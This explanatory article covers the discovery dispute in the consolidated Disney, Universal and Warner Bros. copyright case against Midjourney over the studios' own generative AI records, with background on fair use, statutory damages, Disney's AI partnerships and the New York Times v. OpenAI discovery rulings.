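# Midjourney's demand for the Hollywood studios' internal AI records

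## The lawsuit and the rules for exchanging evidence

*Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Midjourney, Inc.* is a copyright lawsuit in the federal trial court for the Central District of California, in Los Angeles. The plaintiffs belong to three Hollywood groups: Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery. Midjourney, a San Francisco company, sells subscriptions to an AI service that generates images and short videos from written requests. The studios say Midjourney copied their films, programmes and characters without permission when it built the service, and copies them again whenever the service produces a picture of a character such as Darth Vader or Batman. Midjourney's main defence is fair use, a US legal doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

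By the summer of 2026, Midjourney and the studios were also fighting over records of the generative AI tools that the studios use, build and train. Midjourney wants to see these records, and the studios have offered some and refused the rest. The dispute is part of discovery, the stage before a US trial in which each side must give the other relevant documents and data.

### The two complaints

Disney and Universal sued first, on 11 June 2025. It was the first case by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company, according to *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025). Seven companies are plaintiffs, including Marvel Characters, Lucasfilm and DreamWorks Animation, because the copyrights belong to subsidiaries rather than the parent groups.

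Disney and Universal complained to Midjourney privately before they sued, and their letters are exhibits to their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025). Disney's lawyers wrote to Midjourney's founder and chief executive, David Holz, on 4 November 2024, asking which Disney works the company had copied and what it was doing to prevent more copying. Midjourney replied in December that it was reviewing the letter, and the studios say Disney heard nothing further. Universal sent its letter on 30 May 2025, twelve days before suing.

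Midjourney was then about four years old and charged subscribers between $10 and $120 a month. Disney and Universal said it had 2024 revenue of $300 million and nearly 21 million users. They took these figures from press reports and statistics websites, not from the company's accounts.

Warner Bros. filed its own suit on 4 September 2025 over Superman, Batman, Bugs Bunny, Scooby-Doo and other characters. The same law firm, Jenner & Block, represents all the studios, and long passages of Warner Bros. Discovery's *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025) match the earlier complaint. The differences are partly tactical. The lawyer Randy McCarthy told IPWatchdog, for *Warner Bros. Complaint Alleges Midjourney’s Copyright Infringement is ‘Systematic’ and ‘Willful’* (2025), that Warner Bros. had tailored its complaint to the positions taken in the Disney case. The new complaint also covers video in more detail,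 because Midjourney launched its video service a week after the first lawsuit. Warner Bros. alleges that the service at first refused to animate many images of its characters, and that Midjourney removed the block in August and presented the change to subscribers as an improvement. A jury that accepted this account could infer that Midjourney knew which images were a problem and had the means to block them.

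The docket on PacerMonitor (2025) records a joint request on 4 November 2025 to combine the two cases. District Judge John A. Kronstadt, who is in charge of the whole case, granted it, consolidating the cases for all purposes, including trial, under the earlier number, 2:25-cv-05275. A single discovery order can therefore cover all three studios. Discovery disputes go first to Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin.

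### Copying to train, and copying in the images

Midjourney's service runs on a diffusion-based model, as Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* notes. To train such a model, a developer gathers an enormous number of pictures with text describing them. Software adds random noise to the pictures, and a neural network learns to predict that noise so that it can be removed. Over many rounds, training adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights, until they capture how pictures with a given description tend to look. To generate an image, a user types a request, called a prompt. The model starts with pure noise and removes it in stages, guided by the prompt, until a new image, called the output, remains.

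Midjourney has published little about how it gathered and used its training data, so the studios plead much of their account "on information and belief", meaning that they think it is true but cannot yet prove it. Disney and Universal allege that Midjourney downloaded their works with automated tools, made further copies while cleaning and reformatting the data, and then trained on the result. In one interview they cite, Holz said that Midjourney collects "all the images it can". In another, a journalist asked whether the company had sought consent from living artists or for work still under copyright. Holz said it had not, and that there was no real way to trace the origin of a hundred million images. These remarks are good evidence that Midjourney collected images indiscriminately, but they do not establish which films were included, and the studios acknowledge that they will need discovery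 from Midjourney to learn the specifics.

The studios make two accusations based on these facts. The first is that Midjourney infringed their copyrights by making unauthorised copies of their works to develop its models, regardless of what the models later produce. The second is that each image of a studio's character is itself an unauthorised copy or adaptation, which Midjourney then displays and distributes. A court could decide the two differently, for instance by finding that training a model is fair use but selling pictures of Yoda is not. The studios also argue that the trained model itself contains "copies" of their works in the legal sense, because it can reproduce them on demand.

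The complaints include many prompts and the images Midjourney produced in response. The prompt "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" produced an image of Yoda. Midjourney can argue that a user who asks for Yoda by name chose to copy, but that argument is harder to make when the prompt names no character. Disney and Universal report that "Superhero fight scene" returned an image of Spider-Man, and Warner Bros. Discovery reports that "classic comic book superhero battle" returned Superman, Batman and Flash.

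Because the studios picked these examples, the examples cannot show how often the same thing happens to ordinary subscribers. Some support from outside the litigation comes from tests of an earlier version of Midjourney, which the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen published in January 2024. The studios reproduce several of these tests. The single word "screencap" was enough to produce images of Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa. The tests show that the service could produce such images, but not how often it did.

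Midjourney may argue that its subscribers make the images, not the company. The studios therefore plead in the alternative that Midjourney is responsible for its subscribers' infringement, which is the "secondary" infringement in the complaint's title.

The studios' focus on outputs was unusual when they filed, because most earlier suits against AI developers had concentrated on training, as Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) explains. Some judges had held that training can be fair use when the resulting system produces text unlike the works it learned from. That reasoning helps Midjourney less if its system produces recognisable characters. But because outputs vary, the studios may have to argue similarity and fair use image by image.

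The same distinction matters for the studios' own AI records. If a studio trained a model on other people's pictures for internal use, that is arguably comparable to Midjourney's own training, but it is much less comparable to selling Yoda pictures to the public.

### What the studios want, and why the number of works matters

The studios want damages and an injunction. Disney and Universal ask the court to bar Midjourney from copying, displaying or distributing their works, and from offering its image or video service without measures to prevent infringement. The second restriction would force Midjourney to change its product even if the damages were small. Warner Bros. seeks much the same relief, according to the law firm Mogin Law LLP in *Ruh-Roh! Major Studios Charge AI Generator Midjourney With Copyright Violations*.

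The plaintiffs can claim either their actual losses plus Midjourney's profits from the infringement, both of which require proof, or statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The jury or judge sets statutory damages within a range fixed by the Copyright Act, ordinarily $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed. The maximum rises to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. The complaints discuss the unanswered letters and the removal of the video block at length partly because both bear on wilfulness.

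The unit is the work, not the infringing image. If Midjourney's subscribers made a million pictures that copied one film, the film would still count once. What matters is therefore how many asserted works there are, the asserted works being the films, programmes and characters whose copyright the studios say Midjourney infringed. TheWrap's *Hollywood Studios’ First Lawsuit on AI Sends a Warning to Tech Giants* counted 199 titles in the lists that Disney and Universal attached to their complaint. At the maximum, the sum is

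199 × $150,000 = $29,850,000,

or roughly a tenth of the revenue that the studios attribute to Midjourney for 2024. At the minimum it is 199 × $750 = $149,250, which is less than the maximum for a single work.

Any damages award could differ from both figures, since Disney and Universal describe their lists as representative, not exhaustive, and Warner Bros. has its own list. With 2,000 works, the maximum would reach $300 million, a full year of Midjourney's revenue. The parties may also dispute what counts as one work. More than forty of Disney's entries come from *The Simpsons*, most of them single episodes. Forty entries could bring up to $6 million if counted separately, but no more than $150,000 if a court treated the series as one work.

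### The defences that make the studios' AI relevant

Two of Midjourney's many defences explain why it wants the studios' records, and fair use is the more important. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors that a court considers together, none of which has a fixed weight. As the defendant, Midjourney must prove fair use, and the studios hold some of the evidence it wants.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. A court considers whether the copying was commercial and whether it served a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative" use. For an image generator, the court would ask whether using pictures to build a system that makes other pictures serves a different purpose from the originals or supplies substitutes for them.

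The second factor is the nature of the copyrighted work. Imaginative works receive stronger protection than factual ones, so for an image generator the court looks at the kind of pictures used to train it. Animated films and superhero characters are plainly imaginative.

The third factor is how much of the work was taken and how important that part was to the whole. For an image generator, this means asking whether the developer needed to copy entire pictures for training, and how much of a protected character reappears in the outputs.

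The fourth fair use factor is the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value. Here a court would ask whether an image generator's copying costs the owner sales or licence fees. The relevant market includes licensing, which in this case means the actual or potential trade in permissions to use copyrighted works to train or run AI. Disney and Universal raised the issue of that market themselves by alleging that Midjourney competes unfairly with companies that pay for licences and undercuts "existing and potential licensing markets".

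The studios' own AI work bears mainly on the first and fourth fair use factors. On the first, Midjourney can argue that a studio that builds the same kind of tool has conceded that such tools do something new. On the fourth, it can argue that a studio's dealings with AI developers are evidence of whether a licensing market exists and what a licence is worth. The first argument has an obvious weakness, because the statute concerns the defendant's use of the plaintiff's work, not a studio's use of somebody else's work. The second is easier to square with the statute, because a court has to assess the value of the studios' works.

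The other defence is unclean hands, under which a court may refuse relief to a plaintiff guilty of serious misconduct directly related to the claim. Courts rarely accept it in copyright cases. The defendant must also show that the misconduct injured it personally. The law professor Tushnet (2026) reports in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used that didn’t* that Richlin applied this requirement in this case. The defence appeals to Midjourney because, if the studios trained AI on other people's work without permission, it can say that they are suing over something they do themselves.

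### How one side gets documents from the other

In a US civil case, the parties handle most discovery between themselves, and a judge gets involved only when they cannot agree. The process begins with a request for production, a written demand for specified categories of documents or data. Midjourney asked for documents about the studios' development and use of generative AI for images and video, and their policies on it. It also asked for every prompt and output that the studios or their agents had used for the complaints.

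The other side normally has 30 days to agree to a request or object to it. If it objects, it must give reasons and state whether it is holding anything back. The studios objected and made a narrower offer. Tushnet reports that they would produce documents "sufficient to show" certain facts, such as instances in which they had authorised staff or contractors to use generative AI for images or videos intended for consumers and featuring the works they are suing over. This wording would let the studios choose a few documents that establish each fact, whereas a duty to produce "all documents" on a subject would require them to search for everything, including candid emails.

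The lawyers must then try in good faith to settle the disagreement before they take it to court, and they narrow many requests at this stage. If talks fail, the party that wants the documents can file a motion to compel, a request that the court order the other side to produce them. A magistrate judge usually decides the motion and can grant it, deny it or, as often happens, rewrite the request and order part of it. Richlin granted Midjourney's motion in part on 15 June 2026.

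A party has 14 days to ask the district judge to review the magistrate judge's order. Midjourney filed its motion for review on 29 June, the last day. Mealey's reported the motion on 1 July in *Midjourney Urges 2nd Look At Movie Industry AI Use Discovery Ruling* (2026). The district judge can overturn the order only for clear error or a mistake of law, so an argument that was weak before the magistrate judge is even less likely to succeed on review.

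At each of these steps, the lawyers are arguing about the same test, from Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A party may obtain material that is relevant to any party's claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, unless a privilege protects it. Relevance is a fairly low bar. The material need not be admissible at trial, but it must bear on a claim or defence that a party has raised, which is why the lawyers keep returning to the fair use factors in what looks like a procedural dispute.

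Proportionality is the rule that discovery must be worth its cost and burden, given what the case needs. Rule 26(b)(1) lists six things for the judge to consider:

- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount of money in dispute
- each side's access to the information
- each side's resources
- how much the material would help to resolve the issues
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit

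Several of these considerations favour Midjourney. Only the studios have their internal AI records, they are large companies that can afford a search, and they are asking for a great deal of money. But searching three entertainment groups for every experiment with an AI tool would be laborious, and the experiments may be scattered across many departments. The most debatable consideration is how much the records would help. Even a modest search is too much if a studio's private use of AI hardly affects the fair use analysis, but an expensive one may be justified if that use is central. A judge can therefore accept that a document is relevant and still refuse to order its production.

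Under a separate limit, a party can rarely obtain the other side's work product, meaning material that side or its lawyers prepared for a lawsuit. The studios relied on this limit to withhold the prompts they had tried while preparing their complaints.

Midjourney has itself won a proportionality argument. In a separate case in northern California, a group of artists wanted all the datasets that the company had used in training. Bloomberg Law's *Midjourney May Withhold Some Datasets Used to Train AI* (2025) reports that on 27 June 2025 Magistrate Judge Lisa J. Cisneros limited them to the datasets that Midjourney had received from one organisation, the Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network. In the judge's view, only those were relevant to the artists' claims, and demanding more would have been disproportionate. A year later, in Los Angeles, the studios used the proportionality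 argument against Midjourney's own request for more evidence.

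## Midjourney's defence and the studios' known use of AI, 2025 to 2026

Midjourney filed its answer to the Disney and Universal complaint on 6 August 2025, eight weeks after the studios sued. An answer is the document in which a defendant admits or denies each allegation and lists its defences. In its answer, Midjourney (2025) defended how it trains its models and accused the studios of profiting from the kind of AI they were attacking. That accusation led to the dispute over the studios' records.

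### The answer of August 2025

Midjourney says it trained its models on billions of publicly available images, of which only a small fraction "may contain" frames from the studios' films and programmes. It compares training to the way a person learns to draw by looking and practising, and says the model does not retrieve stored images.

Midjourney argues that such training is plainly fair use and that the courts "resoundingly" agree. It cites two rulings from June 2025, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, but overstates them. Both cases concerned books and language models, and the judge in *Kadrey* warned that the ruling did not make Meta's training lawful. Brooklyn Law School explains that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because they made the wrong arguments and did not assemble the evidence for the right one. They had no examples of the model reproducing their books, whereas the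 studios filled their complaints with pictures of their characters.

Midjourney says its users create those pictures. Its terms of service forbid infringement, and it says it cannot know whether a particular image infringes unless the copyright owner points it out. It concedes that it has no measures specific to the studios' works, although it blocks nudity and some violence. It also confirms the studios' figure of nearly 21 million subscribers as of September 2024 and admits that its revenue passed $200 million in 2023.

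Midjourney then argues that the studios "cannot have it both ways" by benefiting from AI tools while suing over the training that makes those tools possible. Its claims about the studios' conduct are all allegations, some better supported than others.

Midjourney's most concrete claim is that "many dozens" of its subscribers have Disney or Universal email addresses. Midjourney runs the accounts, so it is well placed to know. But they are a tiny share of nearly 21 million, and they could belong to artists working on a film, curious employees or people gathering evidence for the lawsuit. Midjourney alleges that the studios or their agents created one or more of the images in the complaint. An email address does not show who approved the subscription or what the subscriber made with it.

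Midjourney also says its service is popular with the visual effects companies and other vendors that the studios hire. This links the studios to Midjourney less directly, because a contractor may choose its own tools without telling the client.

Midjourney's most serious allegation has the least support. In its unclean hands defence, Midjourney claims that the studios are "directly or indirectly" training generative AI on publicly available works, some of which belong to other people. It makes this claim "on information and belief", as the studios do for much of their account of Midjourney's training. The word "indirectly" could cover a studio that only pays for a model somebody else trained, and that would not itself have copied anyone's pictures to train a model.

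Midjourney answered Warner Bros. on 7 October 2025 and raised unclean hands there too.

The studios did not have to respond to these allegations, because under the federal rules they count as denied unless the court orders a reply. Their lead lawyer, David Singer, called the later demand for their AI files a "fishing expedition". He wrote that the studios were not trying to halt AI "or even shut down Midjourney's business", according to The Next Web's *Midjourney turns the tables, demanding the studios suing it reveal their AI*. On this view, the studios' own use of AI is not hypocritical, because they object to the copying of their characters and not to AI. That is a fair reply about the pictures of Yoda but a less complete one about training, which the studios also challenge in their complaints. Singer's remarks do not address the email accounts or the vendors.

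### The joint report of October 2025

Rule 26(f) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the parties to confer early in a case and give the judge a plan for discovery. Disney, Universal and Midjourney submitted their *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) on 22 October. Midjourney had sent its first discovery requests on 1 October, and the studios had sent theirs a week later.

Midjourney listed eight subjects on which it expected to seek evidence. Four of them anticipate the later dispute:

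- the studios' use of Midjourney and other generative AI tools, including use by individual employees or contractors
- any generative AI tools that the studios had developed, trained or fine-tuned, or had thought about developing
- the creation of the images in the complaint
- the studios' use of web crawlers or downloaded data to obtain images, video and other media that they neither own nor license

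Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised set of data. The item about web crawlers is the most pointed, because it concerns whether the studios gather material the way Midjourney does. Midjourney's other subjects included the value of the asserted works and the effect of generative AI on the studios' businesses.

The studios listed fourteen subjects, including how Midjourney had acquired its training data, whether any of it was pirated, and what licences it had negotiated. They also asked about source code, revenue, business plans and the removal of the block on animating some characters.

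Midjourney repeated its accusation in the report, saying it had "reason to believe" that the studios had developed or used other AI models, which "would have been trained on publicly available images and/or text". The words "would have been" suggest that Midjourney was inferring this from how the industry usually trains its models, rather than from knowledge of any studio's dataset. Including text also makes the claim much easier to satisfy, since an ordinary office chatbot would count. Midjourney did say it knew of visual effects companies and other licensees of the studios that had used its service, and that their testimony would be relevant.

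The report records no disagreement over whether Midjourney could investigate the studios' AI use. In their parts of the report, the studios did not object to those subjects or respond to the accusation. The parties told the judge that they expected no unusual privilege issues, but the studios later withheld prompts, claiming work product protection.

They did disagree about time, and the studios' AI use came into that argument. Midjourney described itself as a company with a few dozen employees facing three media groups with thousands each. The studios would all want the same documents from Midjourney, it said, while adding Warner Bros. would increase the material that Midjourney needed from the other side by at least half. It also cited the studios' own experiments with AI when it explained why the case was complex. The studios replied that a longer period would invite overly burdensome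 discovery. Each side asked Kronstadt to adopt its opening proposal:

| Deadline | Disney and Universal | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| End of fact discovery | 17 August 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| First expert disclosures | 14 September 2026 | 7 December 2026 |
| Rebuttal expert disclosures | 12 October 2026 | 19 January 2027 |
| End of expert discovery | 23 November 2026 | 1 March 2027 |
| Last day to file motions | 21 December 2026 | 29 March 2027 |

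The studios and Midjourney had come much closer in negotiations. The studios had offered to end fact discovery on 14 September, and Midjourney had offered 9 October, 25 days later. The parties estimated that a trial would take 14 court days.

The studios and Midjourney also disagreed about how late the studios could add works to the case, which would raise the possible statutory damages. The studios wanted to keep adding works until three months before fact discovery closed, arguing that many of the infringements could be found only through Midjourney's databases. Midjourney wanted a deadline of 26 January 2026 to give itself time to investigate who owned each work.

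The parties also disagreed about interrogatories, the written questions that one party must answer for another. The studios proposed a limit of 25 for each of the three groups, or 75 in total, and Midjourney wanted to limit them to 40. The parties agreed on depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. Midjourney could take 20 from the studios' side, and the studios could take 10 from Midjourney's.

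### Disney's agreement with OpenAI

Outside the court papers, most of the specific evidence of the studios' AI use concerns Disney. This evidence is easy to misread because "using generative AI" can mean licensing characters to an AI company, paying for a model that a vendor has trained, or training a model in-house. Licences and subscriptions are not evidence that a studio has trained a model on other people's work, and a studio that does train a model may use only pictures it owns.

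On 11 December 2025, six months after suing Midjourney, Disney announced an agreement with OpenAI centred on Sora, a service that generated short videos from prompts. Disney said a three-year licence would let people use more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars in Sora videos and in images made with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The licence also covered costumes, props, vehicles and settings, but not actors' likenesses or voices. Disney+ would stream a selection of the Sora videos. The characters included Yoda and Darth Vader, who also feature in the case against Midjourney.

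Disney planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to receive warrants, or rights to buy more shares on agreed terms. The deal was entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licensing fee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Even a completed deal would therefore not have set a simple price for the characters. Disney also intended to become a major OpenAI customer, building products on its models and giving ChatGPT to employees.

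Under the plan, Disney would license its characters to OpenAI and use OpenAI's models. Disney announced no plan to train a model of its own, and it did not say whether OpenAI could train on Disney's films, which is a separate permission from generating images of its characters. The announcement therefore did not clearly contradict Midjourney's statement to the court seven weeks earlier that no market existed for the data needed to train such models.

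The agreement still needed final contracts and board approval when Disney announced it, and it was never finalised. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said that it would discontinue Sora, six months after launching it as a standalone app, and that the two companies were winding down their partnership. CGTN (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, one of whom called the decision "a big rug-pull". They said that Disney and OpenAI staff had met to work on a Sora project the evening before the announcement, and that Disney's team learned of the decision 30 minutes after the meeting.

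Sora used so much computing power that OpenAI's other teams had less, and the company wanted to concentrate on areas such as coding tools and corporate customers. The decision to close Sora seems to have been sudden inside OpenAI too, as Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* points out that the company had published a guide to using Sora safely only the day before.

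Disney never made the $1 billion investment. The transaction had not closed and no money had changed hands, according to CGTN's sources. The episode is nonetheless good evidence that Disney was willing to license its characters for AI on terms it liked. Disney said afterwards that it would still work with AI that respects intellectual property, The Next Web reports.

### Disney's tools for staff and designers

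*Disney employees detail its internal AI strategy*, a Business Insider report from around the time of the OpenAI announcement, describes a staff chatbot called DisneyGPT that uses quotations from Walt Disney. Four employees said that another, codenamed "Jarvis", was in development. These office tools provide little information about training on pictures. Companies often put their own brand on a vendor's system, so the name DisneyGPT does not show who trained the underlying model.

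Disney's technology staff use Anthropic's Claude and the coding platform Cursor, and a company dashboard tracks how much each tool is used, according to AllEars (2026), a Disney fan site relaying another Business Insider report. This use of vendors' models is mainly for writing software and has little to do with Midjourney's requests, which concern images and video.

Disney's work with the software company Adobe is more closely related to the dispute. On 16 June 2026, the day after Richlin's order, Adobe (2026) announced custom AI models for Walt Disney Imagineering, the division that designs Disney's parks. One model turns rough sketches into finished concept art, another generates images in the style of franchises including *Frozen*, *Moana* and *Cars*, and a third tool turns drawings into 3D prototypes.

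Adobe does much of the work of training these models for Disney, customising its general Firefly models on Disney material. It says the customised models are based on Imagineering's own design catalogue and on "licensed and proprietary assets", and contrasts them with models trained on pictures scraped from the internet. Axios' *Disney puts Adobe's AI to work in its parks* (2026) likewise describes the models as trained on Disney's own characters. If this is accurate, the project is nearly the opposite of what Midjourney alleges. However, the assurance about the data comes from Adobe, which is selling the product and did not identify the licensed assets.

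It is also unclear how far the work had progressed. Axios wrote in June that Disney was already using the models, while Adobe said designers would "soon" do so. In November, *Adobe and Disney expand AI-powered storytelling* (Adobe, 2026) still described the designers as "experimenting" with them.

The November announcement extended the partnership to Disney's film studios and its sports network, ESPN. The first planned film projects are custom models for post-production and visual effects. *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling* (Manfredi, 2026) also describes generative models tailored to Disney's properties. The move into film could matter in the lawsuit because Richlin had largely limited discovery to AI work intended for consumers. That limit arguably covers effects in a finished film but not concept art for an unbuilt ride.

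Disney's new chief technology officer, Karandeep Anand, joined in September 2026 with a mandate to standardise the AI systems of its different businesses, according to Cheng (2026), in *Josh D’Amaro Is Dragging Disney Into the AI Era, Kicking and Screaming*. Many executives resented having to change the "proprietary pipelines" that their own units had built. These pipelines do not necessarily include any model that Disney trained, but the account suggests that a search for Disney's AI records would have to reach many separate parts of the company.

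### Universal and Warner Bros.

The evidence about Universal is much less specific. Midjourney did not say how many of the "many dozens" of accounts had Universal addresses rather than Disney ones, so nearly all of them could be Disney's. Any that belong to Universal show employees using Midjourney's model, but they do not show that Universal licensed its films for AI or trained a model.

The email claim does not cover Warner Bros., which had not yet sued when Midjourney made it. The head of Skydance later said, after ousting the DC film chief James Gunn, that AI could become "the biggest creative unlock in modern history", according to GamesRadar+'s *After ousting James Gunn, Skydance boss says AI could become*. This prediction may indicate the studio's direction, but it is not evidence of any AI licence, tool or dataset at Warner Bros.

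Reports about Hollywood as a whole are only weak evidence of any particular studio's use of AI. *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in The Citizen, describes an industry forming partnerships with AI start-ups and using the technology more openly in productions. This makes it more likely that any given large studio has used a vendor's model. Google was reportedly negotiating with several major studios for permission to train its models on their films and series, according to *Google needs Hollywood more than the studios need AI* (2026), a brief gen-ai.news summary that does not name the studios. Such deals would show that studios license their own works to a developer, but not that they train models on anyone else's.

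The studios' own data records would be the best evidence of what they trained AI on, if they trained any. Tushnet reports that they objected when Midjourney asked for documents about third-party datasets the studios had used with any AI tool. A party can object to a request just because it is too broad or not relevant enough to the case, so the objection does not imply that such datasets exist or contain unlicensed work.

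## Earlier rulings on a copyright owner's own use of AI, 2024 and 2025

Before Midjourney made its demand, OpenAI twice asked the New York Times for records of the newspaper's own AI use, in 2024 and 2025. Ona T. Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, refused both demands. Richlin cited these refusals when limiting Midjourney's discovery in June 2026, according to *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*.

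The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they copied its articles to train large language models, which write the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Like Midjourney, both companies rely on fair use as a defense.

### The first refusal, November 2024

OpenAI filed a motion to compel on 3 September 2024. It wanted documents on three subjects:

- the newspaper's use of other companies' generative AI tools
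- its creation and use of its own generative AI products
- its position on generative AI, including remarks outside the lawsuit and what it knew about others training on its articles

Wang denied the motion in *New York Times v. Microsoft* on 22 November. SDNY Blog's *Magistrate Judge Wang* quotes her ruling that the fair use factors require "scrutiny of a defendant's purported use" of the work. The case was therefore "not a referendum on the benefits of Gen AI", on the newspaper's business practices or on whether its employees used AI at work.

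Wang compared the dispute to a copyright owner's lawsuit against a video game company (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang denies OpenAI’s discovery motion*, 2024). The owner might have to produce documents about its dealings with that company, but it would not have to reveal which games its employees play, what it has said about video games in general, or even what other content it has licensed to other game companies. The comparison works well for a newspaper whose staff use chatbots, but less well for a copyright owner that makes video games itself, which is closer to what Midjourney alleges about the studios.

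OpenAI also argued that its tools benefit journalism, and that the newspaper's own use of AI would prove it. Wang answered that only public benefits that come from the copying count in fair use. A reporter saving time with another company's chatbot does not show that the public gained from OpenAI's copying of Times articles.

The newspaper had, however, already agreed to produce documents about its use of OpenAI's and Microsoft's tools in reporting and presenting the news, and about how it trained staff to use them.

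In December Wang applied the same reasoning to further requests, including some about the newspaper's revenue, web traffic and licensing. OpenAI objected that the November order "misapprehends the fair use inquiry in multiple respects", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pushes Back on ‘Erroneous’ Discovery Order in NYT Lawsuit* (2024). District Judge Sidney H. Stein rejected the objections on 30 May 2025, applying the same deferential test that Kronstadt must apply to Richlin's order (Stein, *Order*, 2025).

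### The second refusal, September 2025

By 2025 the New York court was handling the newspaper's case together with other copyright suits against OpenAI, under the name *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The Times had built an internal tool called ChatExplorer that let its employees send prompts to OpenAI's models. In July, OpenAI and Microsoft made a different request, asking for every prompt employees had entered into the tool and every answer they had received.

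This request was more relevant than the first because ChatExplorer ran on the defendants' own technology. OpenAI said the logs would show that its models were "highly creative and innovative tools" and so support its case on the first fair use factor. Microsoft argued that the logs would show that the models were transformative. On the fourth factor, the companies said the logs would contradict the newspaper's claims of market harm and show a public benefit.

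Wang (2025), in *Opinion & Order re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs*, denied the request on 19 September. The first fair-use factor concerns the defendant's use of the plaintiff's work, not the plaintiff's later use of the defendant's product. The relevant uses were OpenAI's alleged copying of articles to build a dataset and train its models, and the alleged copying in the models' answers. Nobody disputed that Times employees used ChatExplorer for tasks unrelated to reproducing articles, so the logs would at best confirm an agreed fact.

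Wang reasoned that the fourth factor depends on whether OpenAI's copying gives readers a substitute for the newspaper, and that the Times cannot be a substitute for itself. Any time or money the Times saved with ChatExplorer would be a private benefit, and would not show a public benefit or an absence of harm.

The companies also relied on the rule that the maker of a product with substantial lawful uses is not liable for contributing to its customers' infringement merely because the product can be used to infringe. Wang held that the newspaper's use could not help them here either, because a copyright owner cannot infringe its own copyrights. That reasoning covers Times articles, but a Times employee could still use a chatbot to copy someone else's. Midjourney faces a similar claim over its subscribers' images, and a studio employee could likewise use an image generator to copy another company's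 character.

Wang added that the request would fail on proportionality even if the logs were relevant. There were more than 80,000 entries, and the Times said its lawyers would have to check each one for privileged material. At a minute per entry and $750 an hour, the cost would be

80,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,333 hours, and 1,333 × $750 ≈ $1 million.

Two lawyers working 60 hours a week would need about 11 weeks to read the logs. OpenAI had called the burden "minimal" because the logs would fit into a spreadsheet of less than two gigabytes, but file size is a poor measure of reading time.

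Seven weeks later Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports. The two decisions are consistent because the public's use of ChatGPT can show whether it replaces newspapers, and one newspaper's internal use of AI cannot.

### The argument and its weak point

The two refusals rest on the same argument:

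1. A party can obtain documents only if they are relevant to a claim or defence.
2. Fair use depends on what the defendant did with the plaintiff's work, and on how that copying affected the market for the work.
3. The plaintiff's own use of AI is not part of the defendant's copying, and it reveals nothing about the purpose or effects of that copying.
4. Records of the plaintiff's AI use are therefore irrelevant to fair use, and the defendant cannot have them.

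The first premise is the discovery rule. The second closely follows the wording of the statute, in which the fourth fair use factor is "the effect of the use" on the market. The third is the most open to challenge. A plaintiff's conduct is not the defendant's copying, but it can be evidence of that copying's effect, depending on the plaintiff.

The best example is the US Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Google v. Oracle*. Google had copied part of Oracle's software for its Android phones, and Oracle had tried and failed to enter the phone market. The Court considered this failure because it suggested that Oracle would not have succeeded even if Google had copied nothing. Oracle's own business was therefore relevant to the effect of Google's copying.

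Stein rejected OpenAI's reliance on this case for two reasons. The Supreme Court had said that such questions are not always relevant, and Oracle had tried to build a phone, whereas the Times had "never attempted to develop and train" its own language model. The second reason would not protect every copyright owner. If a studio had tried to launch an image generator for the public and failed for reasons unconnected with Midjourney, its records would be much more like Oracle's.

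Wang's second opinion also supports only part of the third premise. In a footnote, Wang accepts that the Times's use of OpenAI's models for purposes other than journalism is relevant, but says the newspaper had already produced substantial evidence of it. Wang refused to order the Times to produce the individual prompts and answers because they would have added little.

The argument is strongest on the first fair use factor. Whether OpenAI's copying is transformative depends on what OpenAI did, not on how enthusiastic a newspaper's staff are about AI. The dispute did not involve the second and third factors, the nature of the work and the amount taken.

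### Licensing markets and industry custom

Discovery into a copyright owner's own use of AI is harder to rule out under the fourth fair use factor, because that factor includes the market for licences. Wang went furthest in limiting it in the first ruling, which listed the owner's business relationships with other companies in the defendant's industry among the things a court need not examine. Applied literally, that ruling could exclude even Disney's agreement with OpenAI.

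Evidence about licensing was still available after the New York rulings, because the Times had agreed to produce much of it. This included its licences for the works in the lawsuit, documents sufficient to show every attempt to license those works for AI, and communications about AI licences that it had signed or considered. Stein treated these documents as relevant to whether a "viable market" existed, and upheld the refusal of OpenAI's additional requests partly because the Times was already producing this material. The ruling would therefore give less support to a plaintiff that offered nothing about licensing.

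OpenAI also made a more ambitious argument about licensing, which matters more for Midjourney. It said that if the Times had trained a model on unlicensed data, that would suggest that developers had no workable way to buy licences. Stein responded that the Times had not created any such model and was already producing the licensing documents. Because the Times had no such model, the argument failed on the facts, and Stein did not decide whether it would be sound for a plaintiff that had trained one.

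The theory would still be incomplete, because Stein also held that the relevant market is the one for the plaintiff's own works, not the one for generative AI in general. If a studio trained on unlicensed photographs, that might show that licences for photographs are hard to buy, but it would be only indirect evidence about licences for *Frozen*. Kronstadt nevertheless suggested at a later hearing that the studios' use of copyrighted works could be relevant to licensing markets, according to Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case*.

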